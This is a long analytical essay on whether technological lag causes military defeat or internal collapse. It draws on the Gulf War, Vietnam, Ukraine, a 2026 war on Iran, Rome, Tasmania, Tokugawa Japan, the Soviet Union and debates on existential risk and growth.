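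Better tanks cannot fully explain results like these. The US Marines fought mostly in tanks from the 1960s, without the Army's heat-detecting sights or modern armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army. At the Army's training centre in California, units with the newest American tanks almost always lost mock battles to a highly skilled opposing force that simulated the Soviet-built tanks Iraq used. Poor Iraqi soldiering cannot fully explain the results either. Israel's opponents in 1967 may have been about as badly outclassed in skill, and they still inflicted losses at more than ten times the rate Iraq did.

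### How mistakes and technology combined

Biddle argues that new technology made old mistakes far more damaging. The Guard had piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them in. The piles could not stop a modern shell, and on a flat desert they showed where every tank was. The Guard's forward observers also failed to warn of the attack. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to leave their vehicles and shelter when they heard explosions, so many tanks were probably empty when the Americans opened fire.

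To test this, Biddle used a computer simulation of 73 Easting that the US Army and a research institute had built from detailed records of the battle. The simulated attackers had 68 armoured vehicles.

| American technology and skill | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the battle | Exposed tanks and no warning | 2 |
| As in the battle | No warning | 5 |
| As in the battle | Exposed tanks | About 2 |
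| As in the battle | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No heat-detecting sights | Exposed tanks and no warning | 16 |
| No heat-detecting sights | Exposed tanks | 39 |
| No heat-detecting sights or air supremacy | Exposed tanks and no warning | 40 |
| Full technology, but a strung-out formation | Exposed tanks and no warning | More than 25 |

Attackers with the same American technology still lost more than 70% of their vehicles against a defence that made neither mistake. The sights let American crews see more than 1,600 metres further than the Iraqis could in the sandstorm, but only if the target was exposed. Iraqi tanks hidden below ground level would have come up to fire only when the Americans were close.

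The value of the sights also depended on how well the Iraqis fought. Without the sights, the Americans lost 14 more vehicles if the Iraqis made both mistakes, and about 37 more if the Iraqis left their tanks exposed but had proper warning. The two numbers would be the same if the effects of technology and skill simply added together.

A defender of the technological explanation can reply that technology caused some of the mistakes. Biddle himself says that air attack drove crews out of their tanks, and an army under constant bombing may struggle to prepare at all. The simulation also covers only one battle, in open desert, and tests losses in that battle rather than who would have won the war. With command of the air and so many troops, the coalition would very likely have retaken Kuwait even from a competent army, but with many more deaths. Technology may therefore have been enough to win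 the war but not to keep coalition deaths so low.

Biddle's explanation of the low losses is still the better one, because digging in and posting lookouts needed no advanced equipment. He argues that technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little between equally skilled ones. On this view, falling behind in technology is most dangerous to a state whose army is also badly trained, as China's was in 1894.

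After the Gulf War, American planners mostly continued to believe that air power could achieve most goals by itself. According to *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, the air campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo later in the 1990s strengthened this belief, although local ground forces were fighting in both places.

### Vietnam and Afghanistan

The United States had already lost to a far less advanced enemy in Vietnam. Its aircraft dropped more than seven million tons of bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, over three times as much as in the Second World War. About 58,000 Americans died, and the Vietnamese government later estimated that 1.1 million fighters had died on its side. American troops won most of the large battles, but they left in 1973, and North Vietnam conquered the South two years later.

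In Afghanistan, American air power and local allies drove the Taliban from government in about two months in 2001. The Taliban regrouped, partly in Pakistan, and fought on with rifles and roadside bombs. They retook Kabul in August 2021 as the last American forces were leaving. The Afghan army they defeated had American aircraft and vehicles but depended on foreign contractors to keep many of them working.

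O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, notes that the United States had overwhelming firepower in Vietnam and Afghanistan but kept changing its objectives. Hanoi and the Taliban also had more at stake, because they were fighting for control of their own countries, while the United States could withdraw. As in Hoffman's tournament model, the defenders' greater resolve helped offset their technological lag. North Vietnam also had help from its allies. The Soviet Union supplied it with anti-aircraft missiles, and fear of war with China deterred American leaders from invading the North.

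Famous victories by weaker forces can mislead as easily as famous defeats. Vietnam and Afghanistan show that a determined society can outlast a far more advanced enemy, but not how often this happens. Weaker forces also lost to Britain in Malaya in the 1950s, where the British beat communist guerrillas, and to Sri Lanka, which destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009. Neither Vietnam nor Afghanistan threatened to conquer the United States. In both wars, the less advanced side suffered most of the destruction, and the more advanced side decided when to leave.

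### How often states die

The United States did not try to annex Vietnam or Afghanistan, and since 1945 few states have tried to annex another outright. According to study notes on Fazal's 2004 article, she counted 50 state deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 2003, or about a quarter. Most were violent, but violent state deaths almost stopped after 1945.

Among the states on Fazal's list, buffer states were far more likely to disappear than others, while a state's power was only weakly related to its survival. The weak relationship counts against the claim that the backward will be beaten, since a technological lag is supposed to lead to conquest by making a state weak. The evidence is not conclusive, because power is not the same as technology and the list omits many non-European states that Butcher and Griffiths later added.

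Fazal argues in *State Death* that conquest became rare because the United States promoted and enforced a norm against it. The norm makes conquest less rewarding because other governments impose sanctions, help the victim fight back or refuse to recognise the new borders. Kuwait had no technological answer to the Iraqi army, but a coalition that Iraq could not overcome reversed the conquest within seven months.

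Other changes since 1945 could explain part of the decline. Nationalism has made foreign populations harder to rule, and trade lets a rich country buy what it once might have seized. Nuclear weapons have made war between great powers far more dangerous. These changes happened together, so researchers cannot easily tell how much of the decline the norm itself caused.

The norm has limits too. It did not stop North Vietnam from conquering South Vietnam in 1975, and it did little for places whose independence few governments recognised, such as Tibet, which China took over in 1950–51. It also does not prevent domination without annexation, as when the United States overthrew Iraq's government in 2003 and occupied the country. And if the norm depends on American enforcement, weaker states are relying on the goodwill of the most powerful one.

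### A cheap defence for states that lag

Nuclear weapons can protect a state even if its other forces are hopelessly outdated. Suppose that an attacker would gain *V* from conquest but lose *L* if the victim retaliated with a nuclear weapon, and that the chance of this is *q*. Leaving aside the other costs of war, attacking pays only if:

*V* > *qL*

If the conquest is worth 100 and the harm from losing a few cities is 5,000, the attacker needs *q* to be below 2%, which means being more than 98% sure that it can prevent or intercept every retaliatory strike. Better tanks and aircraft make little difference unless they help it do that. Whether AI could help is a separate question. The defender needs only a few weapons that can survive an attack, built with technology that the United States had in the 1940s and 1950s.

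North Korea is the clearest example. Its economy is less than a fiftieth the size of South Korea's, but it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has since built missiles that can reach the United States. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. Nuclear weapons may explain the different outcomes, but North Korea had already survived for half a century without them. It had an alliance with China and thousands of artillery guns within range of Seoul.

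Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, although Israel and Britain both had nuclear weapons. A threat to use them is most believable when the survival of the state is at stake. Trying to build them can also provoke an attack, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

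### Ukraine and the return of conquest

Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. It never had full control of them, so it may not have been able to use them as a deterrent. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in February 2022. Fazal's 2022 essay *The Return of Conquest?* calls the invasion the most threatening test of the norm against conquest since the Second World War.

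Russia had a much larger air force, many more long-range missiles and a defence budget about ten times as large as Ukraine's, but its army failed to take Kyiv. Badly supplied columns stalled on the roads, and Russian aircraft never gained control of the sky. Ukraine then narrowed the gap with Western weapons and its own inventions. It had almost no navy but used missiles and explosive drone boats to push Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea.

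At the end of 2025 Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine's territory, but Ukraine still had its own government and foreign policy, so by the usual definition Russia had not conquered it. Russia had still taken far more land than almost any other invader since 1945. The norm against conquest failed to deter the invasion, but it affected what followed. In October 2022, 143 countries voted at the United Nations to condemn Russia's annexations, and five voted against. Western governments also sent Ukraine weapons and money, and few victims of conquest before 1945 had received as much.

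NATO's conventional forces were stronger and more advanced than Russia's, but its members refused to fight Russia directly in Ukraine, largely because they feared nuclear escalation. Nuclear weapons can therefore protect a state from more advanced rivals while it attacks a neighbour that has none.

### What superior technology achieved in Iran

Iran faced a much wider gap. It had no modern air force, no nuclear weapon and no great power willing to fight for it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says that Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's uranium-enrichment plants. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began a larger war. O'Connor reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Maven, an AI-enabled system that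 helps commanders choose targets, made the pace of the strikes possible. By the end of the first month they had hit 13,000 targets.

One of the first strikes hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. O'Connor cites press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

President Donald Trump's goals in the war with Iran ranged from destroying its ballistic missile capabilities to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). By June the strikes had done significant military damage, but Pakistan Today judged the nuclear and political goals unresolved (*Trump's Iran war goals only partly achieved*, 2026). Iran's leader, Khamenei, was killed, but his son succeeded him and the state survived.

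Iran also found ways to hurt a stronger enemy without matching its aircraft. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) describes hits on radars, satellite communications and aircraft at American bases in five Gulf states. Iran also blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, through which about 20% of the world's crude oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes. Iran resumed the blockade after a ceasefire broke down in July, according to *U.S., Iran at odds over talks as Hormuz standoff persists* (Xinhua, 2026).

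Bombing did not eliminate Iran's missiles either. Bloomberg's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026) reported, citing intelligence assessments, that Iran probably added Russian-made weapons to its stocks during an eight-week truce. In July the American commander reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Yet in November, Ben Ari (2026), writing for the Israeli outlet Ynet, cited an American estimate that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half its pre-war stock.

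Some analysts have gone further and treated the war as an Iranian success. Shuker and Milburn wrote in mid-July 2026 that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace (*Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*). Arquilla concluded in August 2026 that strategic air power had failed again, even with the help of AI (*The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*).

Later events make Shuker and Milburn's judgement look too strong. The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026) reported that in September negotiators discussed reopening the strait in return for an end to the American blockade of Iran. On 4 December, Iran's blockade of the strait and the American blockade were both still in force. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that day that Iran called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. The US military said it had turned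 back or redirected at least 163 vessels and had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out through the strait in recent months. Trump argued that the American blockade was choking Iran's economy and that he needed no deal.

Superior technology let the United States and Israel kill Iran's leader, wreck its known nuclear plants and cut off much of its trade, but it has not forced Iran to accept their terms. The war is a poor test of whether they could conquer Iran, because they never sent an army to occupy it.

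The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish how much Iran has or where it is. Reuters reports that Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites or visit a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. If the uranium survived, the strikes may have delayed an Iranian bomb while giving Iran's leaders a stronger reason to build one.

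## Does technological stagnation cause collapse from within?

In Andreessen's version of the claim, societies must grow or die, whether or not they face an enemy. Anyone defending this has to explain why a society would fall apart while using the same technology it had managed with for generations. Joseph Tainter, whose definition of collapse is the usual starting point, offers the best-developed explanation.

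### Paying for complexity

Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, argues that societies deal with problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, laws, specialists and soldiers. Each addition takes labour, money or energy, and most of them work. But people first try the solutions that need the fewest resources, so later ones tend to achieve less with the same resources. Economists call this diminishing marginal returns.

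One of Tainter's examples is a 1924 Soviet study of schooling. Each of the first two years raised a worker's skills by an average of 14.5%, the third year by 8%, and each of the next three by only 4 to 5%. Another is American health care. He divides life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health, and finds that this ratio fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. The ratio is a harsh test, since life expectancy cannot double every time spending does. The extra years may also still have been worth the money.

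A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the process could end in collapse. Suppose a society with complexity *C* uses *C* units of resources to maintain that complexity and gains benefits worth 20√*C* units.

| Cost of complexity | Benefit | Surplus | Surplus if new technology doubles the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 75 | 175 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 225 | 300 | 75 | 375 |
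| 400 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The surplus is largest at a cost of 100. Beyond that, each new office or regiment costs more than it brings in. At 400 the surplus is gone, so a bad harvest or an invasion that the society could once have survived may destroy it. If a new source of energy or a better technology doubles the benefits, the surplus is largest at a cost of 400. But it disappears again if growing complexity raises the cost to 1,600.

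In this theory, stagnation brings a society down indirectly. New problems keep arising, and without new technology the society has to pay for every solution out of the same income.

### Rome

Tainter's main case is the Western Roman Empire. Conquest was profitable at first because the Romans seized wealth that their victims had accumulated over generations. After that, they had to pay for governing and defending each province with taxes on its yearly harvest. These taxes barely covered ordinary costs, so emperors paid for emergencies by putting less silver in the coins. Nero began this in AD 64, when he cut the silver content of the denarius from 98% to 93%, and two centuries later the coin was almost worthless.

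Between 235 and 284 the Roman Empire had 26 legitimate emperors, perhaps 50 usurpers and almost constant war. It survived because Diocletian and Constantine doubled the size of the army and built a larger government to pay for it. These changes preserved what Rome had but brought in no new wealth. In Tainter's account, peasants then fled from heavy taxes and farmland went out of use. Eventually the government could not pay its mostly Germanic troops, who deposed the last emperor in Italy in 476.

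Archaeology has undermined part of this story. An essay for History & Policy (2006) describes how, from the 1970s, archaeologists collected ancient pottery that modern ploughs had brought to the surface. They could date many pots to within ten or twenty years, which let them estimate how many settlements each region had at a given time. In most of the empire, the number peaked in the fourth century, when farming was supposed to be failing. The inflation was also less damaging than it seems, because landowners held their wealth in land, gold and purer silver.

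These surveys make it hard to argue that the Roman economy collapsed before the Roman state did. But they cannot show how heavily the government taxed each peasant or how well he ate, so a crowded countryside could still have been poor.

The eastern half of the empire is even harder for Tainter to explain, because it had the same institutions and much the same technology, yet outlived the western half by many centuries. The historian Peter Heather blames the difference mainly on invaders. According to HistoryNet's *The Fall of the Roman Empire*, he argues that centuries of trade, diplomacy and war with Rome had turned the small tribes across the frontier into large confederations. Then the Huns drove several of these peoples into the empire in 376–80 and 405–8. By 440 the newcomers had formed two powerful alliances, the Visigoths and the Vandals. They destroyed Roman armies and then occupied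 or ravaged the land whose taxes would have paid for new ones.

*Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies* argues that Rome fell because its neighbours became more advanced. It treats this as one of several recurring patterns in which a complex society falls because of its dealings with simpler ones nearby.

Tainter can reply that Rome had survived earlier invasions and that this one was fatal because the state had no reserves left. The History & Policy essay concedes that the government could not raise much more revenue after 400, partly because defending against Persia had already used up the spare capacity, and that farmers without tractors or artificial fertiliser could not easily grow more food. Technology therefore limited how well Rome could defend itself. But it had imposed a similar limit for the previous five centuries, in the east as well as the west, so it helps explain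 why the west was vulnerable but not why it fell when it did.

Other internal explanations for the empire's collapse do not depend on technology. *Demographic-Structural Theory and the Roman Dominate* suggests that the west was declining from about 350, well before the fifth-century invasions, because too many members of the elite were competing for too few positions. Luke Kemp makes a similar argument about many societies. A Publishers Weekly review (2025) of his book *Goliath's Curse* describes his theory of "diminishing returns on extraction", in which elites competing for status cause coups, rebellions and mismanagement. A greedy elite and a costly government would both result in high taxes and a weak army, and nobody can directly measure the return on Roman complexity, so historians have trouble telling the two explanations apart.

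### Two ways out

Tainter does not think collapse is inevitable. The eastern Roman, or Byzantine, empire came close to it in the seventh century, when Arab armies took Syria, Palestine and Egypt, its richest provinces. It could not afford a bigger government, so it shrank the one it had. The emperor Heraclius halved military pay in 616, and a later government halved it again in about 659. Soldiers received land instead, provided their families kept serving. Cities shrank to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic.

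The cheaper army fought better because its soldiers were defending their own farms. After 840 the empire nearly doubled in size. Its one important new weapon was Greek fire, an incendiary liquid that helped save Constantinople from Arab fleets. Otherwise its technology stayed much the same, and it recovered by doing less. A society in Tainter's trap can therefore escape without catching up technologically or inventing a solution, although the people who lived through the change lost a great deal.

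Western Europe kept adding complexity and found new ways to pay for it. Several states' armies grew tenfold between 1500 and 1700. The cost of putting one soldier in the field rose by 500% in the decades before 1630, and interest on war loans rose from 18% in the 1520s to 49% in the 1550s. In Hoffman's tournament, this spending made European weapons better. Tainter considers it an arms race that gave no state lasting security, and thinks Europe could not have afforded it without wealth from overseas and, later, fossil fuels. He credits luck as well as ingenuity, because Europeans could not have known these resources were there to find.

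He also expects diminishing returns from research. The work that led to penicillin cost no more than $20,000, and later cures have cost far more. In an interview with Utah State University, he predicted that, barring unforeseen developments, innovation would become "either unproductive or unaffordable". A technology that could do research cheaply would be one such development.

### Can a society forget its technology?

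A society can lose technology it once had, which is worse than stagnating. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, uses Tasmania to explain how this happens. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and cut them off.

When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had the simplest technology of any society on record, with about 24 kinds of tool. Mainland Aboriginal Australians had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

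In Henrich's model, each person tries to copy the most skilled member of a group of *N* learners. Most copies are worse than the original, typically by an amount *α*, which is larger for harder skills. But people make different mistakes, and a few of them stumble on an improvement. The spread of the results is *β*. Henrich assumes that they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. A learner's most likely level of skill is then *α* below that of the person he copies, and the best of *N* learners will on average be *β*(*ε* + ln *N*) above that level, where *ε* is a constant of about 0.577. The best person in each generation therefore differs from the best in the last one by:

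Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

Since everyone copies the best person, the group's average skill changes by the same amount. It stays constant when Δ*z* is zero, which gives the critical population:

*N*\* = exp(*α*/*β* − *ε*)

If *α*/*β* is 7, *N*\* is about 616, so a group with more learners than that gradually improves the skill and a smaller one loses it. Harder skills have a higher ratio and need far more learners, because *N*\* grows by a factor of about 2.7 each time the ratio rises by one. Henrich starts from the archaeologist Rhys Jones's estimate that 4,000 Tasmanians lived on the island at contact. He leaves out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise the skill, which gives about 800 learners. The table compares this group with one of 4,000 learners, a number chosen only to illustrate a larger network.

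| Difficulty (*α*/*β*) | Critical population | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9*β* | +2.3*β* |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9*β* | +0.3*β* |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9*β* | −0.7*β* |
| 9 | 4,551 | −0.1*β* | −1.7*β* |

Isolation would thus make people lose moderately difficult skills while they kept improving the easy ones. This can happen without anyone becoming less intelligent or less interested in good tools. The decline stops once the remaining version of a skill is simple enough for a group of that size to maintain.

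The archaeological record fits this pattern. At Rocky Cape, in north-west Tasmania, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. Three thousand years later the ratio was one to fifteen, and by about 3,500 years ago the bone tools had disappeared. Fish bones vanished from sites across the island at around the same time, and Europeans later reported that the idea of eating fish disgusted Tasmanians. Stone tools, which were easier to make, became somewhat finer.

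Critics doubt both the evidence and the model. The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered, in which case Tasmanians never fished much. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for their needs. He compared foraging societies and linked complex tools to harsh environments and to how often people moved, rather than to population. Krist Vaesen and three colleagues argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that models like Henrich's produce the effect only under implausible conditions, and that evidence from archaeology and from living foragers contradicts the models' predictions.

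Henrich anticipated some of this. He compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the cold southern tip of South America, where people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish. They made fishing nets, canoes, sewn clothes and a bone-tipped arrow that took fourteen steps and seven different tools. If Tasmania's climate made such things useless, Tierra del Fuego's similar climate should have done the same. He also shows that the critical population stays the same if many people learn from their parents, as long as some copy the most skilled, though skill then changes more slowly.

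The comparison is a good answer to the argument from climate, but one island is not enough to show that population was the cause. In several laboratory experiments, larger groups kept difficult skills better than small ones, which gives the model some support. It is more convincing as an account of how societies can lose technology than as a history of Tasmania.

Even if Henrich is right, the loss of technology did not cause Tasmanian society to collapse. It had lasted about 10,000 years in isolation, longer than any state in history, when British colonists with guns arrived in 1803. Within about thirty years, violence, disease and forced removal had reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred.

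### Tokugawa Japan

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns had more than two centuries of order with very little military progress. A small foraging society might last a long time because it has little to lose, but Japan had about 30 million people, and in the eighteenth century its capital, Edo (now Tokyo), was one of the largest cities in the world.

Japanese armies used tens of thousands of muskets in the civil wars of the late sixteenth century. After the Tokugawa family destroyed its last rivals in 1615, it restricted gunmaking to a small number of licensed workshops. By 1850 European soldiers had moved from matchlocks to flintlocks and then to percussion muskets, while most Japanese gunners still used matchlocks much like their ancestors'. After the government crushed a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had no large war until the 1860s.

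Military technology stagnated partly because of how the shoguns kept the peace. They limited the lords' castles and warships, and made them spend about half their time in Edo and leave their families there as hostages. A lord who could freely experiment with new cannon would have been a threat. In this case, the policies that slowed technology made collapse less likely.

Other parts of Japanese life did progress. Farmers used better seeds and more fertiliser, and a large publishing industry grew up in the cities. But the population stopped growing in the early eighteenth century and stayed almost level for over a hundred years. If a lack of growth turns people against one another, as Andreessen believes, it should have done so then. Famines in the 1780s and 1830s killed hundreds of thousands of people. There was some conflict, too. Peasants protested more often, and in 1837 a former official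 led an uprising in Osaka that burned much of the city, though the government put it down within a day or so.

The shogunate fell in 1868, fifteen years after Perry's ships arrived. Debt and discontent had weakened it, but it had survived both for decades, and its opponents united against it only after it gave in to foreigners. Japan's long peace also depended on the sea and on no great power trying to invade, so a stagnant state with a land border might not have had two centuries of peace.

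### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union is the best modern case for collapse through stagnation, because no foreign army ended it. Stalin had industrialised the country so that it would not be beaten, and in the 1950s its economy grew fast enough to alarm Americans. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) report that growth slowed steadily after 1960 and then halved between 1975 and 1980. They also report that Soviet scientists received almost 11% fewer foreign patents in 1985 than in 1981, although the country was spending a growing share of its income on research.

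The lag was worst in computing. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made 8,668,000, or 170 times as many. Soviet generals thought their existing weapons were good but worried about the next generation, which would depend on microelectronics. Some wanted a crash programme like the one that had built Soviet missiles and hydrogen bombs in the 1950s, but by the 1980s the economy could no longer easily support one. The military already took 15 to 20% of national output, at least four times the American share.

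Western firms could also spread the cost of new technology by forming alliances and making parts wherever it was cheapest. The Soviet bloc had almost no part in this. Brooks and Wohlforth think this isolation explains why the lag became much more serious in the 1980s, and why Gorbachev wanted to open the economy as well as cut the cost of the Cold War. In October 1986 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the country would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

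Brooks and Wohlforth argue that economic decline produced much of the demand for Gorbachev's new ideas about security, which many scholars believe ended the Cold War. Their best evidence is that many conservative officials who disliked those ideas also accepted that the Soviet Union had to cut its commitments abroad. The timing also fits their argument, since Gorbachev at first planned to increase military spending and turned to large unilateral cuts only in 1988, when his attempt to speed up growth had failed.

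This is a strong explanation of why Moscow retreated from the Cold War. It is a weaker explanation of why the Soviet state broke up, which is not what Brooks and Wohlforth set out to explain. Their own figures suggest that stagnation and collapse were separate stages:

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 4.1% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | −12% | −13% |
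| Budget deficit, share of GDP | 2.4% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| Internal debt, share of GDP | 20% | 22% | 36% | 43% | 55% | – |

The Soviet economy was still growing slowly in 1989. It began to shrink sharply only after Gorbachev had loosened central planning without putting a working market in its place. The government also printed money to cover part of its growing deficits while keeping most prices fixed, which emptied the shops. The fall in oil prices in 1986 had already cut the country's foreign earnings, and in the first half of 1990 it paid out $11.8 billion more in convertible currency than it received.

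Other countries have fallen behind at a similar rate without breaking up. Brooks and Wohlforth report that the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy in the decade before 1985. Between 1893 and 1913, Germany's economy grew by 90% and Britain's by 56%, also a gap of about one point a year. Britain responded by changing its foreign policy. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that decline hurt the Soviet Union more because its single rival was already richer and was allied with most of the other advanced economies. This explains why Soviet leaders were under more pressure, but they still had to choose how to respond.

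Gorbachev chose to allow open criticism and contested elections, and mostly refused to use force. Wohlforth argues that Gorbachev's restraint in Central Europe in 1989 was to be expected, since the cost of intervention had already deterred Soviet leaders from invading Poland in 1980–81. But cost does not explain why he allowed political freedom at home. China was poorer and further behind in technology, yet its leaders sent troops against protesters in Beijing in June 1989 and kept one-party rule.

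Nationalism determined how the Soviet Union broke up. Russians were only about half the population, and each of the fifteen republics had its own government and a formal right to secede that it had been unable to use in practice. In *The Decline Of Soviet Power*, Katz quotes Gorbachev's warning that ethnic tension could endanger "the destiny and integrity of our state". Once the republics held competitive elections, nationalists could take over governments that already existed. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. In August 1991, a failed coup by hard-liners destroyed what remained of Moscow's authority. In December, more than 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence, and the union was dissolved before the end of the month.

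Cuba and North Korea are the most useful comparisons, because both were further from the technological frontier than the Soviet Union was. Both lost Soviet aid. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third in the early 1990s, and famine killed hundreds of thousands of North Koreans later in the decade. Yet both governments survived for decades afterward. Unlike the Soviet Union, they did not allow competitive elections, had no national republics seeking independence, and did not have to match the United States weapon for weapon.

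A lag can therefore persist for a long time if a government has modest ambitions and is willing to let its people suffer. The Soviet lag mattered because Soviet leaders wanted their country to remain a superpower, and stagnation convinced them that they had to change the system. The way they changed it, together with the country's national divisions, then brought down the Soviet Union.

### Is standing still more dangerous now?

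A newer argument about humanity as a whole comes from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that global stagnation could be dangerous because people have already invented ways to destroy civilisation, such as nuclear weapons, but not reliable protection against them. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if they stay in the same spot.

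The argument depends on how small risks add up. If the world's present technology carried a 0.1% risk of destroying humanity each year, the total risk over a thousand years without progress would be 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If continued progress instead tripled the annual risk for a century and then produced defences that eliminated it, the total would be 26%. Stagnation may therefore carry a risk today that it did not carry for the Tasmanians or the Tokugawa shoguns, because none of their technology could have ended humanity.

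In a growth model from 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic reason why the risk might fall. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they are willing to spend a larger share of their income on safety. Risk first rises with growth and then declines, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth adds to the danger in the short run but gets humanity through the dangerous period sooner. In the model, however, catastrophe may be impossible to avoid, however fast the economy grows, if risk rises quickly with the size of the economy and safety research soon yields little.

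Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add that speeding up all technology equally shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous level. In the example above, doubling the speed would cut the dangerous century to fifty years and the total risk from 26% to 14%. But if the faster pace also doubled the annual risk to 0.6%, the total would be 26% again, and any larger increase in annual risk would make acceleration harmful. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

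Growth creates dangers as well as defences. In conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish "state risk", which comes from living with a technology, from "transition risk", which comes from developing it. If a single experiment could cause a disaster, running it ten years earlier does not make it safer, and rushing it may make it more dangerous.

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the link between wealth and safety. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, he objects that Aschenbrenner's model makes consumption the source of the risk, although new technology is the more plausible source of the worst dangers. A rich society can consume less for the sake of safety, but that would not stop it from inventing something lethal. A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, who objects that the model treats safety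 policy as one decision by the whole world. Real governments compete, and each may accept a risk to everyone to gain an advantage for itself.

These objections weaken the case for maximum speed more than the case against permanent stagnation. If nuclear arsenals carry a constant risk of war, a world that never learns how to reduce it will probably have a nuclear war eventually. Governments can also reduce that risk through arms control, which takes no new technology. And they could speed up some technologies more than others, for example by funding better vaccines and disease monitoring while restricting work that makes viruses more dangerous.

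## What happened to powers that lost a technological lead?

A country that has just lost a technological lead is still nearly equal to its rival, unlike Qing China. When the United States overtook Britain around 1900, British workers still produced more per hour than those of almost any other country, and in 1906 British shipbuilders launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the most advanced battleship in the world. Such a country can copy its rival's inventions within a few years and arm itself about as well. The danger is that slower growth shrinks its share of the world's resources until it can no longer afford the commitments it took on as leader.

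### Two ways to gain from a technological revolution

*The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021) compares two mechanisms by which leading countries lose their place. In the standard account, a country takes the lead by dominating invention in a few fast-growing "leading sectors", such as cotton or chemicals, and exports the new products at monopoly prices until rivals learn to make them.

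Ding's alternative explanation is the diffusion of a general-purpose technology, which keeps improving, has uses across most of the economy and makes other inventions more valuable. Electricity is the usual example. Firms have to redesign their factories and retrain workers before they gain much from such a technology, so the advantage goes to the country where it spreads most widely.

| | Leading sectors | General-purpose technology |
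|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | Soon after the main inventions | Often decades later |
| What puts a country ahead | Inventing first | Adopting more widely |
| Where productivity grows | In a few new industries | Across many industries |
| Which skills matter most | Those of top scientists and inventors | Those of a large number of ordinary engineers |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology raises productivity by 30% wherever people use it. Country A starts using it five years before country B, but A spreads it to another 1% of its economy each year, while B spreads it to another 3%. B catches up two and a half years after it starts. Twenty years after A began, the technology has raised A's productivity by 6% and B's by 13.5%.

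### How Britain took the lead

In 1760 Dutch income per person was about 35% higher than Britain's. Britain first overtook the Netherlands in 1808, and by 1840 it was about 10% ahead of the Dutch and 75% ahead of the French. British industrial growth peaked in the 1820s.

Cotton boomed too early to explain this, because its growth was already slowing from the 1780s. It also accounted for 43% of the increase in the value of British exports between 1800 and 1860, but only 8% of the increase in national income. Steam came too late to explain it, since Manchester had only about 32 steam engines in 1800 and steam added little to British productivity until at least the 1830s.

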